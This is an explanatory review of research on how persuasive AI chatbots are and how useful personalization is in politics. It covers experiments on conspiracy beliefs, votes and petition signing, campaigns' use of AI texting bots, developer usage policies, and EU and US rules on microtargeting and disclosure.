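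Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, compared conversations with a model to generic information. They recruited people who suspected a conspiracy in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Some discussed their theory with a model, others read a list of the known facts, and a control group discussed something unrelated. Compared with the control group, the conversation reduced belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. These reductions were 5.6 and 6.5 points larger than those from the list of facts, so the list reduced belief by only about 1 point.

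This is the best evidence here that answering a person's own belief helps, and the difference is more than ten times the gain from personal data in the British experiments. But it doesn't isolate the gain from targeting, because the list only stated facts, whereas the model argued a case and could also raise doubts, ask questions and point out what was still unknown. A well-written generic argument would probably have done better than the list. Conspiracy theories may also be unusually well suited to tailored replies, because believers cite very different evidence even for the same theory. By contrast, voters who disagree about the minimum wage have probably heard most of the arguments, and many of them share the same objections.

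### Conversations about candidates

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) applied the method to three elections. People talked to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates, then said how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows how much more often people chose a candidate after talking to the model supporting that candidate than after talking to the one supporting the opponent.

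| Election | Candidate | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 |
| | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 |
| | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures overstate the effect of a single conversation because both groups heard a case for one side. In the United States, support for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a pro-Harris conversation, and support for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a pro-Trump one. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects might differ in a real campaign.

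In the Canadian experiment, support for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after the standard conversation, but by only 2.5 points when the model was instructed to avoid facts and evidence. There was no such clear difference for Carney.

The Polish experiment also included conversations without personalization, which changed vote choice about as much as the standard personalized ones. Personalization did seem to affect how likely one group was to vote at all. The standard pro-Trzaskowski conversation raised this likelihood by 4.4 points among Trzaskowski's supporters, and the effect disappeared without personalization. Nawrocki's supporters showed no similar effect. Because the experiment tested several versions of the conversation on two groups of supporters, one such result is weak evidence that tailoring mobilizes voters.

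### AI against expert persuaders

If models were especially good at tailoring an argument to a person, they should be more persuasive than skilled humans even when both write the same amount. Earlier research found little sign that models had any advantage over humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies published up to May 2025 and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between the two.

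Newer models do have an advantage over human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared them with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 8.2 points more than ordinary people did. Its lead over the debaters was still 4.1 points after 43 of them had spent eight hours studying their own transcripts and the model that had beaten them.

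The lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took around 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. With the limits, the estimated difference was 0.0 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations lasted as many turns as before, so fewer turns do not explain the drop.

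This makes it unlikely that the AI was much better than a good debater at judging what each person needed to hear. It said more, and said it faster. The experiment limited length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Quantity may matter less for some beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, roughly halving the length of the model's replies did not make them detectably less persuasive, although the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points.

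### Memory and repeated contact

A single conversation may be too short to show the value of personal data. A chatbot that remembers someone for weeks could learn which arguments they respond to and earn their trust. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea at Google DeepMind, though on relationship advice rather than politics. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day with a chatbot. One version remembered earlier conversations. Another had a profile based on a long survey of the person's psychology, life events and hobbies, which is far more than most campaigns know about a voter. A third had no personal information.

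People noticed the personalization, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or see it as more competent. Closeness and perceived competence both rose over the five days in all three groups, which suggests that repeated contact mattered more than personal data. After the first day, people with a personalized chatbot were less inclined to take its advice, though this gap later narrowed, mostly in the survey group. The researchers suggest that a chatbot can feel intrusive if it seems to know someone too soon. But the version with memory had no stored information to use on the first day, so its instructions to personalize may have put people off.

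In a task at the end, however, people whose chatbot had a memory accepted more of its plausible suggestions than people whose chatbot had no personal information (P = 0.027). This result was exploratory, and the team did not correct it for multiple comparisons. The participants were also looking for advice, and nobody was trying to change their politics, so a chatbot that argues with the same voter for weeks could have quite different effects.

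## Campaign use, election results and rules

A persuasive text has to reach a person, hold their attention, change their view and then change what they do. Almost all the experiments on tailoring cover only the change of view, because researchers pay people to read or reply and then ask for their opinion. For a campaign, the steps multiply:

$$\text{votes gained} = N \times r \times c.$$

Here $N$ is the number of people contacted, $r$ is the share of them who engage, and $c$ is the share of those engaged who then vote differently. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a 0.43-point gain from personalization, which could affect only $c$, and only if a changed opinion leads to a changed vote.

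### What campaigns have tried

Campaigns were already using AI to address individual voters in 2024, though often crudely. One of India's largest business messaging companies told WIRED that more than 50 million calls with AI-cloned voices were made in the two months before that year's general election. In some, a politician's voice greeted the voter by name, which is very limited tailoring. In the United States, Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, used an AI phone caller named Ashley. According to Reuters, it used voters' profiles to steer conversations towards their main issues. Daniels lost the primary, but one result can't show whether the calls helped.

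Most campaign use of AI was less visible. AAPC (2025), the trade body for American political consultants, reported that its members used AI in 2024 for drafting, visuals and voiceovers, partly to save time. By March 2026, 57 percent of the 213 consultants in AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) used AI every day, up from 34 percent a year earlier. They most often valued it for drafting proposals and internal material (38 percent) and summarizing research (37 percent). Writing emails, texts and fundraising appeals ranked lower, and tailoring messages to individual voters was not among the eight uses in the results.

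Republican strategist Sara Fagen, a former political director in George W. Bush's White House, predicted at a Harvard event that campaigns would one day press a button and give 20 million voters 20 million different campaigns, but "probably not in '28" (Pazzanese, 2026, *You like Ike*).

In the 2026 midterms, some campaigns used AI chatbots to text with voters, a use closer to the conversations in the experiments. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a human nearly always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes bots that are given campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, adopted the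 bots despite being "personally pretty against AI", because he wanted voters to feel that the campaign was listening.

The companies that sell these bots make larger claims. Tom Carroll of Convos told NPR that its assistant answers within 30 seconds in any language. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had signed up roughly 50 by July 2026. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political said that some people talk to its agent for hours. Both companies also sell, or at least promise, information from voters' replies, which a campaign can use to shape its later messages. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, expects the data that AI companies gathered in this election cycle to help them aim future advertisements at very narrow audiences.

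### How many people reply

The best public figures come from Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, used Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had classified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, less than 1 percent. Santalucia gave a reply rate of 5 to 10 percent for Vector Political, so either the two companies' audiences differ a lot or they count replies differently.

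Taylor won easily, but without a comparison group the Wisconsin figures can't show how many votes the bot changed, if any.

A rough calculation still shows that the reply rate matters more than personalization. Suppose the conversations won over 5 in every 100 people who replied, which is generous for an American election. That would yield 500 votes from the 1.1 million people contacted. Using personal data to make the conversations 5 percent more effective, as in the British experiments, would add 25 votes, while doubling the reply rate would add 500.

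Ben Tappin, who also led the 2022 test of targeted video advertisements, makes this argument about digital persuasion in general in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025). Tappin notes that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones. By comparison, even the 70 percent advantage of the targeted videos is small.

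However, this argument is based on how much exposure varies, not on how cheaply a campaign can increase it. A campaign can't decide to go viral, and it may already have texted every number it has. A model can write better wording for almost nothing, and that wording improves every contact. Hackenburg and colleagues add that nobody knows how often AI persuasion would replace other persuasion that people would have encountered anyway.

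Tailoring might also add more votes by getting people to reply than by persuading them once they do. In the Wisconsin example, a first text that raised replies by 10 percent would add 50 votes, twice as many as personal data would add during the conversation. The experiments in the previous sections can't detect this benefit because their participants had already agreed to take part.

Voters' distaste for these tools works against campaigns that use them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain to judge a described campaign contact on an issue they cared about. The contact was with either a human or a chatbot, and its stated aim was either to inform or to persuade. In both countries, people judged the chatbot more harshly on five of six measures. They found it less acceptable, less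 beneficial and more of a threat to their autonomy, trusted the organization behind it less, and said they would be more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. A stated aim of persuading, rather than informing, had similar negative effects.

On the remaining measure, willingness to take part, the chatbot had no such consistent penalty. So people may dislike AI canvassing without refusing it, and a campaign may lose their trust later. However, the participants were reacting to a description, whereas a real text arrives among many others. Stefanie Party, an Ohio voter who sometimes gets five political texts a day, told NPR that even with personalized information, "I really have no idea who's on the other side".

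### From a changed view to an action

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured what people do after talking to an AI. The experiments took place in September 2025 and March 2026 with 14,779 British adults, who each talked to a model for about seven minutes. The model either urged them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as facial recognition or child poverty, or discussed something neutral such as recycling. To count as signing, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate site and agree to receive updates.

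The persuasive conversations raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised donations to the organization behind the petition, but only by £0.08 on average.

The researchers then tested whether the versions that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

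With so few versions to compare, these correlations are very imprecise. By a standard calculation, the first could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the second anywhere from −0.6 to 0.8. The results for the factual prompt are better evidence that a strategy can be good at changing opinions without being as good at getting people to act. In the second experiment, it was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model choose among all the techniques during the conversation raised it by 23.7.

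That last strategy was the closest the study came to tailoring, since the model could adapt its approach to the person's replies. Its advantage was modest, and combining several techniques might help even without adaptation. Neither experiment compared conversations with and without personal data.

We therefore can't assume that the small gain from personalization on opinions carries over to behavior, where the gain could be larger or zero. Few tests of tailoring have measured behavior. The cancer charity experiments did, and tailored posts raised more money than generic ones in only one of two attempts. Hackenburg and colleagues include personalized versus generic messaging among the comparisons that researchers urgently need to repeat with behavioral outcomes.

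They also found that opinions moved mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who did. A campaign that wants its supporters to act gains more from identifying them than from tailoring an argument to each one. Signing is also easier than voting, because it takes a minute and comes straight after the conversation, whereas an election may be weeks away.

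### Small effects and close races

In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that warnings about AI and elections underestimate how hard mass persuasion is. A larger supply of persuasive text does not give people more time for politics, and each message competes with party loyalty, news, friends and the other side's campaign. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news, and that AI will matter more by helping groups with few resources produce content and monitor others.

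Small effects could still matter because elections can be very close and AI outreach is cheap. In 2024, Adam Gray won a US House seat in California by 187 votes out of about 211,000. If the other side had texted 200,000 voters there and got the same reply rate as in Wisconsin, about 1,800 people would have replied. Persuading 5 percent of them would have won about 90 votes. If all 90 had switched from Gray, his margin would have shrunk by about 180 votes, almost enough to change the result.

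This reply is sound for AI outreach in general, but it gives little support for tailoring, which would account for about 9 of those 180 votes. It also depends on only one side using the technology. Since nobody knows in advance which races will be that close, a campaign has to pay for outreach in many races where it doesn't change the result.

*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported after the midterms that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use AI in advertising. The party had suffered heavy losses, but those losses alone don't show that the ads failed. Ads made with AI also aren't necessarily tailored to particular voters.

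### Developers' policies

OpenAI's framework for severe risks originally tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In April 2025 the company stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, so new models no longer had to stay below a persuasion threshold before release. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

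OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibited all political campaigning. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 allowed ordinary political writing but prohibited deceptive uses and the targeting of voters.

Such policies are hard to enforce. In the March 2026 survey, 74 percent of consultants used ChatGPT and 42 percent used Anthropic's Claude. Much of that use may be internal work that breaks no rule, but a developer can't easily tell a consultant's draft from anyone else's. The models don't reliably refuse either. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to argue for immigration or against the minimum wage, and they did so in every conversation. A campaign can also run an open model on its own computers, where no developer sees how it is used.

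### Which step the rules affect

Few laws deal with tailoring itself. The table shows the step at which each rule acts.

| Rule | Step | Limit on tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| EU political advertising regulation | Reaching people | Strict limits on personal data |
| EU AI Act, high-risk category | Changing views and votes | Duties for the system, no ban |
| US ruling on AI voices | Reaching people | None, but calls need consent |
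| Bot rules in North Dakota and California | Holding attention | None, but the bot must identify itself |
| US state laws on deceptive media | Changing views | None if the content is not deceptive |

The EU's political advertising regulation, which has applied since October 2025, comes closest to regulating microtargeting. Online advertisers may use personal data to target political advertisements only if they collected the data directly from the person and the person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, they may not build profiles from sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions. These rules would bar advertisers from targeting people with a purchased voter database. They apply less clearly to a chatbot that learns a person's views by talking to them.

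Google and Meta ended political advertising on their platforms in the EU, citing the new obligations. This restricts the reach of both generic and tailored advertisements far more than the law required, though parties can still post unpaid content.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. Their providers must assess and manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The category excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software for organizing a campaign. It would include a texting bot built to win votes, but a general chatbot only if someone adapted it for that purpose. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

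American rules focus on deception. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, AI calls imitating Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire residents to skip the state's 2024 Democratic primary. The Federal Communications Commission then ruled that the existing law on artificial voices covers AI, which makes such calls illegal without the recipient's consent. The ruling does not cover text conversations. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules on AI in campaign advertising, saying the existing ban on fraudulently impersonating candidates applies whatever the technology. Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (October 2026) reported that the political use of AI was still unregulated at the federal level.

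More than half of US states have laws on AI in election material, but most cover fabricated or misleading images, audio and video. These laws don't prohibit truthful text written for one voter. According to NPR, North Dakota and California require campaign bots to identify themselves in their first message, and New Jersey was considering a disclosure rule.

### Whether warnings and labels help

Disclosure rules are based on the assumption that people who know about a technique are harder to influence with it. Carrella and colleagues tested this for personality targeting in three studies with 666, 432 and 669 people, all of whom scored unusually high or low on openness. Each person rated ten real British Facebook advertisements that suited their personality and five that did not. A pop-up warning of possible microtargeting appeared before half of the suitable advertisements. In the later studies,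 the pop-up said that the advertisement seemed to have "a style tailored to appeal to you".

On a five-point scale of persuasiveness, matching advertisements without a warning scored 0.15 to 0.22 points higher than the others. The warning lowered their scores by 0.03 to 0.06 points, a drop that was statistically significant only in the third study. The team concluded that the warnings made no practical difference, and suggested that some people may have taken them as confirmation that the advertisement suited them.

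That conclusion is a little too strong. The team counted any drop smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, but a drop that size would remove more than half of the targeting advantage in every study. In the third study, the estimated drop was more than a third of the advantage. The warnings clearly did not eliminate the advantage, but they may have reduced it. The researchers also compared targeted advertisements with mismatched ones, and they measured ratings, not changes of opinion.

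Labels that mention AI may do more harm to a message. *The Disclaimer Effect*, a podcast episode about an AAPC Foundation study, reports that an AI disclaimer lowered an advertisement's credibility even when people had made it by traditional means, which makes the label a poor guide for voters. The newsletter Anchor Change argues that a chatbot talking to a voter should identify itself, but that "AI was used" on a targeted message is about as informative as "computers were involved".

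Voters object to some campaign uses of AI more than others. *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) describes an AAPC Foundation poll of 1,568 likely voters in which 95 percent called it unacceptable to fabricate a video of an opponent. Only 51 percent said the same of fundraising emails and texts written by AI without disclosure, and 46 percent did when the use of AI was disclosed. Many voters may struggle to judge what a campaign's chatbot tells them. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a national poll from July and August, only 20 percent of Americans said it was easy to check whether AI-generated information is accurate.
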